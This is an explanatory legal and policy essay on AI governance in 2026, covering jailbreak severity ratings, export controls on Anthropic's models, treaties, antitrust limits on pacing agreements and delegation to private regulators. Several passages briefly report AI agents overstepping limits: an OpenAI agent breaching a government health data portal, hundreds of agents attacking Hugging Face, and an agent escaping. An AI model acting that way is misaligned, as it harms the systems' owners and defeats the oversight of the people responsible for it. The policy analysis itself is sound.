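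A jailbreak's severity rating therefore depends heavily on what other available tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds a famous software flaw. In December 2021, when supposedly nothing else could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be level 0. This makes sense for a single old flaw, but it also means that ratings fall as models across the industry become more dangerous. Once several developers have released models with a harmful ability, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in another model gets a low rating.

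The scale gives Anthropic and the officials common terms, but the result still depends on who does the scoring. According to Anthropic, the capability gain from the June bypass was about zero, which would have made it level 0, but according to the officials, the bypass opened up the full abilities of Mythos and so would have scored much higher.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, rate it, and choose a response based on the rating, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. CNAS's criteria are similar to the companies', but include whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or through long tasks that a model carries out by itself, instead of how much effort an attack takes.

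There is a fair case for letting companies write the first draft of the scale, because they see the most jailbreaks, no agreed standard existed, and Anthropic has invited criticism from outside the industry. But the companies have too much at stake to do the scoring. Amazon, for instance, reported the June bypass, sells access to Claude through its cloud service, belongs to Glasswing and is helping to write the scale. The government could adopt much of the companies' draft and still do the scoring itself.

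### Is using a hosted model an export?

The June 12 order relied on an unusual reading of export law. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has regularly sent such letters to stop chip sales to specific customers in China but has never sent one this broad.

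Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

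Both provisions concern exports, and it isn't obvious that Anthropic had exported anything. Someone who uses a hosted model sends it a prompt and gets back an answer, but never receives the weights or the source code. For foreigners inside the United States, the department relies on the concept of a "deemed export", which treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person as sending it to that person's home country. That argument depends on whether letting someone use a model "releases" the technology in it.

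The department's past practice suggests that remote access to a model is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the export control bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

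The government's best argument may be that access to a model gives away the technology bit by bit. A foreign developer can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. But if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make compiled software a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat window one.

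As an alternative, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested treating individual answers as controlled technology when they contain information needed to build a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, because a user plainly receives an answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't specify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

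Critics also object to the letter's breadth and to how the department issued it. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries and applied it to every foreign national, including those of close allies. The members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice steps that the statute requires before an emerging technology is identified. Kessler confirmed there had been no interagency review and said "is informed" letters don't need one.

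A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the department lacks the power now, but that is modest evidence, because legislators sometimes write a bill just to remove doubt. The restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees has a firmer basis than the rest of the order, at least for those who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release. Overall, though, the critics have the stronger argument about ordinary users. An order limited to the weights, or to users in the countries that the rule mentions, would have been much easier to defend.

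The courts may never decide whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have it struck down, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic, meanwhile, had complied and negotiated. An order of doubtful legality can be nearly as effective as a lawful one when the developer is losing customers every day.

Congress or the department could define such controls more clearly without revealing secret tests. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish a control with technical parameters that apply to every developer. De Mooy cites encryption export rules, which set public thresholds in bit lengths while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

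### OpenAI's limited release

In the same month as Anthropic's case, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day, releasing a preview to about 20 companies.

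It is not entirely clear what roles OpenAI and the government played in choosing those companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which sounds like consultation. But according to Quartz (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. If that is accurate, officials could veto individual customers, and OpenAI was carrying out government decisions under its own name.

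OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and no order compelled it. But it agreed while Fable 5 was still offline, so it had just seen what could happen to a developer that officials considered uncooperative. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported that OpenAI also said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The restricted stage lasted about two weeks, compared with 19 days for Anthropic's shutdown, and OpenAI never had to withdraw a model that people were already using. A government that wants to delay a model will usually do less damage by asking before launch than by ordering a recall.

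OpenAI later submitted its Astra model to the government's voluntary review, according to CBS News. No comparable deal to limit a release by Google, Microsoft or xAI appears to have become public. Public knowledge of release agreements therefore comes from two companies' dealings with an administration that was still working out its procedure.

That last point is also a partial defense of the secrecy. In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist argues that nobody has a rigorous test yet, so officials are not hiding one, and that the main benefit of early review is a head start on new cyber abilities, which a government would want to keep private. This explains why officials might not publish their methods, but not why they can't publish who is eligible for early access or how long a review may last.

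### Who can use Mythos now?

By December 2026 any suitable organization could apply for access to Mythos, but the general public still could not use it. The current version, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organizations can get access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

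Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work. Defense Access covers tasks such as analyzing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals and organizations can apply for it, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organizations that test defenses by attacking them with permission, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access, the top level, covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government".

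The government has kept a role in choosing users after giving up its formal controls. It had no license requirement to enforce after June 30, but Anthropic continued to coordinate with it on widening access to Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 came out in September, at first only to a set of US organizations, according to tbreak. Anthropic now appears to choose users itself at the lower two levels, and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

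Foreign governments have waited longer. The EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 only in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed giving it access, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported. The agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did the UK's AI Security Institute, although it had tested the original.

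## Can developers negotiate with foreign governments or with one another?

A developer can make its own agreement with a foreign government, but it can't bind its country unless that country has authorized it to do so or later approves the agreement. Developers have less freedom to make agreements with one another, because agreeing to slow down their research or take turns releasing models may break antitrust law. Encouragement from officials would do little to protect them.

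### Who can speak for a state?

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs. Article 7 sets out who can commit a state to a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so because of their office. Ambassadors and accredited conference delegates can agree on a treaty's text within their postings. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document from the state naming them as its representative, unless the states involved have shown that they do not require it. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

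Article 7 doesn't require the representative to be an official. In the invented example of the two rival states, Astria could give full powers to the chief executive of its largest developer, who could then negotiate and sign the testing treaty with Belmar. If the executive signed without authority, the signature would have no legal effect under Article 8 unless Astria later confirmed it. Belmar would bear most of the risk, because Astria could wait to see whether it liked the deal before confirming it.

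An agreement that a company signs for itself is a contract, even if its government was closely involved. The leading case is *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1952. After Britain took the company's dispute with Iran to the League of Nations, the company and Iran settled it in 1933 with a new oil concession. When Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, Britain sued, arguing that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. The Court rejected this argument because Britain was not a party to the concession. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties, so the Court could not hear the case.

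A contract with a foreign government can still have force, since it can require arbitration and set damages, which many treaties don't do. But if an Astrian developer breaks its contract with Belmar, Belmar's claim is against the developer rather than Astria. A treaty is also harder to leave than a company's pledge. Finke quotes Article 56 of the Convention, under which a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. No such rule stops a company's new management from dropping a pledge.

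### What American law adds

The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for an American citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence it in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US government measures. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Congress passed the Act after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to Paris on his own initiative to ease tensions with France. Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under it, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions.

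Most of what developers do abroad is well outside the Act. A company that offers a foreign agency access to its model, or negotiates to build a data center, isn't trying to influence a dispute with the United States. If an American executive had secretly urged an allied government in June 2026 to retaliate against the export controls on Fable 5, that would have been much closer to what the Act forbids. Even then, a prosecutor would face serious free speech objections, and the word "citizen" may cover the executive but not the company. The Act doesn't apply if the U.S. government has given permission.

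The Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send Congress the international agreements that the United States makes. Since 2023 it has also covered non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. It doesn't cover a developer's own agreement with a foreign government, because the United States isn't taking part. The administration could therefore use a company to obtain terms that it would have had to report if an official had signed for them. If officials also wrote to the foreign government to back the company's promise, Congress would have a good case for seeing those letters. However, the rule on non-binding instruments exempts those made under defense or intelligence authorities, and this exemption could apply here because the NSA leads the classified testing under the June order.

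The US government could lawfully put a developer's engineers on its delegation, ask the company to explain its tests to foreign officials, or suggest terms for the company's own contracts. It could also give a company executive full powers to negotiate and sign a treaty. But the president would still need the Senate's consent to a treaty, or another legal basis for an executive agreement, so sending a company to negotiate doesn't increase what the president can promise.

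### When the developer breaks the promise

The rules of attribution in international law determine when private conduct counts as a state's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly apply them. A company's conduct is not normally the state's, even if the state licenses the company or owns shares in it. The exceptions that matter most for developers are in Articles 5, 8 and 11.

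Suppose an Astrian developer releases a model on day 20, while the joint team is still testing it.

| Rule | When the release counts as Astria's own act | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | The developer is using governmental authority that Astrian law gave it | Astrian law lets the developer certify that testing has ended, and it certifies this falsely |
| Article 8 | The developer acts on Astria's instructions or under its direction or control | A minister tells the developer to go ahead |
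| Article 11 | Astria acknowledges the release and adopts it as its own | The government declares the release to be Astrian policy and keeps the model on sale |

Under Article 5, Astria would remain responsible even if it proved that the developer had misused its authority, because a separate article covers such misuse. Article 8 is harder for Belmar to use. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that funding and equipping a rebel force did not make the United States responsible for the force's abuses. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in question. By that standard, Astria's general influence over a developer would not be enough. Article 11 requires a state to do more than praise the conduct. Iran became responsible for the 1979 occupation of the American embassy in Tehran after its leaders endorsed the occupation and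 decided to continue it.

None of these exceptions applies if the developer releases the model because a competitor has just released one. Astria has still broken the treaty, because it promised Belmar that no model would come out before testing ended. Belmar only has to show that one did. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention prevents Astria from pleading that it had no domestic law to stop the release. Similarly, if the developer hides a training run, Astria has broken the compute clause by failing to report it, even if its officials were honest.

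Astria would be in a better position if it had promised only to take reasonable steps to prevent early releases, because it could fulfill this duty to supervise even if a developer misbehaved. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a river, the International Court of Justice explained that such a duty requires suitable rules and a certain vigilance in enforcing them on private operators. A law with inspectors and penalties would probably be enough, but a pledge that nobody checked probably would not. A state that depends on developers therefore has good reason to prefer the weaker promise, though its treaty partner has equally good reason to insist on the stronger one.

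States have some duty to supervise even without a treaty. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts against the rights of other states. Australia said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal this year, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Nothing suggests that the United States ordered the breach or adopted it, so it is very unlikely to count as an act of the United States. Whether the United States government failed to supervise OpenAI depends on what officials knew and could reasonably have done, and governments disagree about how far this duty extends to computer networks. Each incident, however, makes it harder for a government to claim that the next one was a surprise.

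### Deals that come close to diplomacy

Microsoft's agreement with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, may be the closest a developer has come to representing its government. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed what they call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in close consultation with both governments. It contains security assurances about how G42 will use American technology. The New York Times reported that American officials had discussed the terms in detail and that G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

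Despite its name, the agreement is between the companies. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. The United States has no treaty claim against the Emirates, much as Britain had none against Iran in 1952. Washington's leverage came from export licenses for the advanced chips G42 wanted. The US government thus got a foreign company to accept American security terms and relied on Microsoft to enforce them. This worked well for a single buyer of American technology, but it would be a poor model for dealing with a state that needs nothing from the company.

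In May 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a program of deals directly with governments. It offered to help countries build data centers and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, while its partners would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project in the United States. OpenAI said it would coordinate the deals with the US government and aimed for ten at first. The first deal was for a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with G42 as the local partner. In July 2025, OpenAI also signed a voluntary memorandum with the British technology department that is not legally binding.

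OpenAI promises only its own products and services under the program, though it presents the program as a way to spread "democratic AI", which sounds like foreign policy. It can't promise that the US government will keep allowing their export, as the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models showed. A foreign government that relies on an American developer for access to models therefore also relies on the US Commerce Department, whether or not any US official has signed an agreement.

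US officials have occasionally told a company to talk to a foreign government itself. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that Nvidia would have to hold its own discussions with Chinese officials about chip sales, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025). Greer's statement would make a Logan Act prosecution extremely unlikely, but it did not make Nvidia a representative of the US government. Nvidia had permission to speak only for itself and could not offer a change in export controls, which was probably what China wanted most.

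MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the company's Mythos model. The EU's cybersecurity agency eventually got access. These were Anthropic's decisions about its own product, and they legally committed nobody else. But such decisions affect which countries can defend themselves, and countries denied access may reasonably suspect that the US government was involved, as it was in June 2026.

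### Parallel pledges and the Paris Call

Companies in rival countries can also make similar promises without dealing with each other. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments that closely resembled the pledges from the Seoul summit. Singer (2025) compared the two texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. In both, companies promise to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up internal structures for safety. Some of the wording is identical. The Chinese text has more on securing data and infrastructure and includes a line on open-source models, while the Seoul text puts more weight on red lines and on what a company will do if a model crosses one.

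The Chinese pledge also has ties to the government. The think tank that announced it belongs to China's industry ministry, which also guides the industry alliance that led the effort. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese pledge may therefore be an early version of regulation, whereas the Biden administration's 2023 commitments have not led to a federal law.

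Singer hoped that such pledges could serve as a temporary arrangement until the governments built a permanent one. The pledges give both sides a shared vocabulary, but no Chinese company promised anything to an American company or to the US government. If DeepSeek stopped testing its models, OpenAI would have no grounds for complaint and no reliable way to find out.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on November 9, 2026, goes further because states and companies signed the same document. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Canadian government's list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The ten companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Cohere, and four civil society groups also signed. Global News' *Canada joins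 AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan as a signatory. Japan attended the meeting but is not on the Canadian list.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of who promised what:

| Signatories | Main promises |
|---|---|
| Developers | Tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks; let qualified independent experts evaluate them; have ways to shut them down; strengthen internal oversight |
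| Governments | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders; set up confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Both | Build a common framework for evaluating models; publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository; improve early warnings and incident reports |

This division of labor is sensible because each signatory promises things within its own power and nobody speaks for anyone else. The repository could be useful if developers actually publish results in a standard format, because outsiders could then compare models. The Call isn't a treaty, though, both because companies signed it and because it is non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the content was right but would never work without regulators to follow up.

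The Call's list of signatories makes follow-up even harder. Only France and Canada signed alongside leading developers of their own, Mistral and Cohere. The United States, whose government has the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, didn't sign, even though its treasury secretary was at the meeting. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The three EU members can rely on the AI Act for part of what the Call covers, but they could already do that before they signed.

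The American companies have thus promised six foreign governments things that their own government hasn't asked for in the same form. That is lawful, and it is increasingly normal for executives to join meetings of government leaders. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that France brought several executives to a working lunch with G7 leaders in June, and that a new UN-backed commission on AI pairs chief executives with heads of state. But a foreign government shouldn't take an American company's signature as a sign of what Washington will do.

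### Agreements among developers to slow down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about the pace of AI research, and more than 1,300 eventually signed. They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control AI systems, especially as AI does more of the work of building AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier", but didn't say how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

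Amodei made a more specific proposal on September 12, which the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* divides into three steps. First, companies would let in independent evaluators, as Anthropic already plans to do on its own. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. For instance, a model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before further development. Developers might also limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, the arrangement would extend to non-democratic countries, with international inspections.

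Admitting the evaluators poses little antitrust risk, because a company can do so without consulting anyone. The common limits pose more risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright ("per se"), including price fixing and most bare agreements among competitors to restrict output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that breaks the Act can face criminal fines, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

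A good motive offers developers limited protection under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. In 1990 it condemned a boycott by lawyers who wanted better pay for defending poor clients, although many people thought their cause was just. Developers would argue that a pacing agreement is different because it concerns the safety of the product itself, and that without common standards customers may not trust AI at all. This argument has a decent chance under the rule of reason, but a court that considers the agreement a bare restriction on output may condemn it without weighing the argument.

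The antitrust risk therefore depends heavily on how developers design the agreement. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second carries much less legal risk. An agreement on the order of releases would be among the riskiest, since each developer would in effect be giving its rivals a period without competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly reduces the risk for joint research, but it mostly doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members research on their own. Two companies that agreed to cap training compute might therefore be committing a crime, even though two governments could lawfully agree to the same cap by treaty.

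Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18 for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs point out that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the day he published them. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

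On that evidence alone, the case looks rather weak. Calling for an industry to slow down is not an agreement to do so, and courts require more than similar behavior to prove one. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, but it asked the government to act, and competitors may lawfully lobby together even for a rule that would reduce competition. The suit would be stronger if private messages showed that the executives had agreed on what each would do. It has probably already made lawyers at these companies more cautious about joint discussions of timing, even legal ones.

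#### What could the government approve?

Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated the talks "or at least" enabled them, but that it wouldn't need to take part. The protection would vary greatly with the form of approval:

| Form of approval | Effect |
|---|---|
| Officials privately encourage the agreement | Almost no protection |
| The Justice Department issues a business review letter | The department says it doesn't intend to sue, but customers and states still can |
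| The government approves a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defense against antitrust suits for conduct within the agreement |
| Congress passes an exemption | Protection as broad as the statute |
| The government sets the limit itself by law | Developers obey a rule and don't need an agreement with each other |

In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued before the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved. The Court held that this gave them no antitrust immunity, because they had not obtained approval in the way Congress prescribed. A developer that agreed with its rivals to slow development on a White House adviser's informal encouragement would be in much the same position.

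The Defense Production Act is the most interesting existing route to an agreement between developers. Officials must chair the meetings at which companies draw up the agreement, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement couldn't reasonably achieve its purpose. This is more government participation than Amodei thought necessary, but it benefits the public because someone other than the developers would decide whether a limit was meant to protect safety or market share. The agreement would also have to serve national defense, which seems plausible for limits on models that can attack infrastructure but less so for a general slowdown.

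Developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue for structured safety talks instead. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown among today's leaders would save them money and could protect their position, but that doesn't make the safety concern false. A narrow exemption for sharing incident reports and test methods would cover much of what is urgent without letting the companies decide together how fast to compete.

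Developers currently lack even basic US antitrust guidance on working with one another. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026, but had not issued one when aicentral reviewed the subject this summer in *The “Safety” Cartel*. American approval also wouldn't bind other countries. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls the EU's case against German carmakers that had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. It ended in 2021 with fines of €875 million. A pacing agreement could commit developers to do more for the public rather than less, but European officials would want to judge that for themselves.

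### Who should do the talking?

The United States and China have so far left formal talks on AI to government officials. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The US government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the time, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. By September, American officials had suggested asking developers in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026).

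At the summit in Washington that month, the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump made clear that he wouldn't slow American AI down or share the country's lead with China, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety at the meeting, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but neither that article nor The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness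 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions a new agreement on AI.

This slow progress is the best argument for company channels. The Center for American Progress argues that if the two governments won't engage seriously, companies, civil society and other countries should keep the dialogue going until they do, as scientists and climate campaigners have done on their own issues. Companies also know things that diplomats don't. OpenAI's engineers can explain how hundreds of its agents came to attack Hugging Face far better than any treasury official can, and an honest account from them might do more to persuade Chinese developers of the danger than a warning from Washington.

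MacCarthy and Schonander want officials to lead the talks. They favor a modest format in which specialists from government agencies regularly exchange technical practices without trading concessions. They blame the disappointing talks in Geneva in May 2024 partly on a mismatch, because the United States sent mostly technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. If they are right, sending executives would be a poor remedy, because executives would bring more technical knowledge to an American team that already had it, along with a commercial interest in the outcome.

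Developers also have their own disputes with China. American officials accuse the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and before the September talks China's state broadcaster attacked Anthropic by name in a post. The broadcaster set two conditions for discussing rules: the two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington should first prove that its rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits. An American developer could hardly be neutral in judging which threats are genuine. Only the US government can meet the second condition, which is nearly the opposite of letting companies police themselves.

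The arrangement would also be lopsided. Chinese developers work closely with their government, so a Chinese company in such a channel might well be speaking with official approval, while its American counterpart might not even know what the US government wanted. The American company could reveal a good deal about its research and learn little in return. Chinese officials might also mistake its statements for an offer from the US government.

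Company channels are best suited to exchanging facts, such as how an agent escaped or which test detects a dangerous ability. Promises to hold back a model or accept inspectors involve a choice between safety, revenue and national advantage, so officials have the stronger case for negotiating them. A channel for reporting incidents needs both companies and governments. Only the developer is likely to know within hours that an attack came from a runaway agent and not from a military unit, but a rival government would have little reason to believe the developer unless the developer's own government vouched for the account. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would therefore first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents.

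## Does domestic law let a government hand these tasks to companies?

American law lets companies propose rules, collect information and run tests for the government, as long as an official can reject or change what they do. This condition applies only when the government hands over legal authority. A developer that signs a pledge receives none, so the condition doesn't cover most of what developers have promised the US government. Officials who use threats to get a promise may break a different rule, which became important in 2026 when the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off.

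### Who has the last word?

The private nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that limits when the government can hand its power to private bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) gives two reasons for it. The first is that the Constitution assigns powers to particular branches of government, which can't give them away. The second is that a company with power over its rivals may use it against them, depriving them of liberty or property without due process.

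The second reason comes from *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers in each district negotiate wages and hours with the miners, and made the results binding on smaller producers. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the companies making the rules often had interests opposed to those of the companies that had to obey them.

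Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices. The producers were just as self-interested as before, but a federal commission could now approve, reject or modify their proposals.

Making the industry's body public doesn't solve the problem by itself. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, to write performance standards jointly with the Federal Railroad Administration. The standards affected freight railroads, which own most of the track Amtrak uses and compete with it for space. The freight railroads sued, arguing that Amtrak was a private company. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that it was governmental, because Congress had created it and federal officials controlled its board, its mission and, in practice, its budget. But in 2016 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals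 court in Washington, ruled for the freight railroads, holding that due process forbids even a public body to regulate its competitors if it has a commercial stake. That court upheld the rest of the law only after removing a clause that could have let an arbitrator overrule the Railroad Administration.

The most recent Supreme Court decision on delegation to private bodies, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), sets a fairly low bar for allowing it. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private nonprofit to estimate how much phone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service. The challengers complained that the commission rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court upheld the arrangement 6-3 because, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the nonprofit gives only non-binding advice. It was enough that its recommendations could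 not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

Under the working test, a private body may assist if a public agency keeps control of the decision, meaning the legal power to reject a proposal. An agency could meet this test even if it had too few engineers to understand the proposals and approved everything developers sent it.

### Can a private body enforce the rules?

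Courts mostly agree on how private bodies may propose rules. They disagree about letting them investigate and punish.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit corporation, is the best-known lawful example of a private regulator. It writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and fines them. Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, can change any of them, and can reconsider a penalty from scratch. Congress first authorized this structure in the 1930s, and courts have upheld it repeatedly since then.

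In 2023 FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, for allegedly disobeying an order to stop charging customers fees that FINRA considered unreasonable. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that this was probably unconstitutional, because a brokerage that can't trade would probably go out of business before it could win an appeal. The court let the proceeding continue but barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA thus kept nearly all its powers, except the power to shut a firm down on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

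The disputes over horseracing go further. In 2020 Congress authorized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose national rules on doping and track safety and help enforce them under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down because the FTC couldn't review the Authority's policy choices. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FTC rewrite the rules. The Fifth Circuit then struck down the enforcement powers instead. After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider their horseracing decisions, and they split:

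| | Sixth Circuit, December 2025 | Fifth Circuit, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Authority under the FTC's control? | Yes, at least in some applications of the law | No, because it runs enforcement itself |
| Is later review of penalties enough? | Yes, and the FTC could also require the Authority to ask permission first | No, because penalties normally take effect at once and firms may settle to avoid the risk |
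| Result | The law stands | The enforcement provisions are unconstitutional |

Part of the disagreement is about procedure. The Sixth Circuit was considering a challenge to the whole law, and such a challenge succeeds only if the law could never operate validly. Someone who had paid a fine without prior review might do better in that court. The Fifth Circuit (2026) thought that *Consumers' Research* made no difference to its earlier ruling. That reading is defensible because the nonprofit in *Consumers' Research* gave advice and punished nobody.

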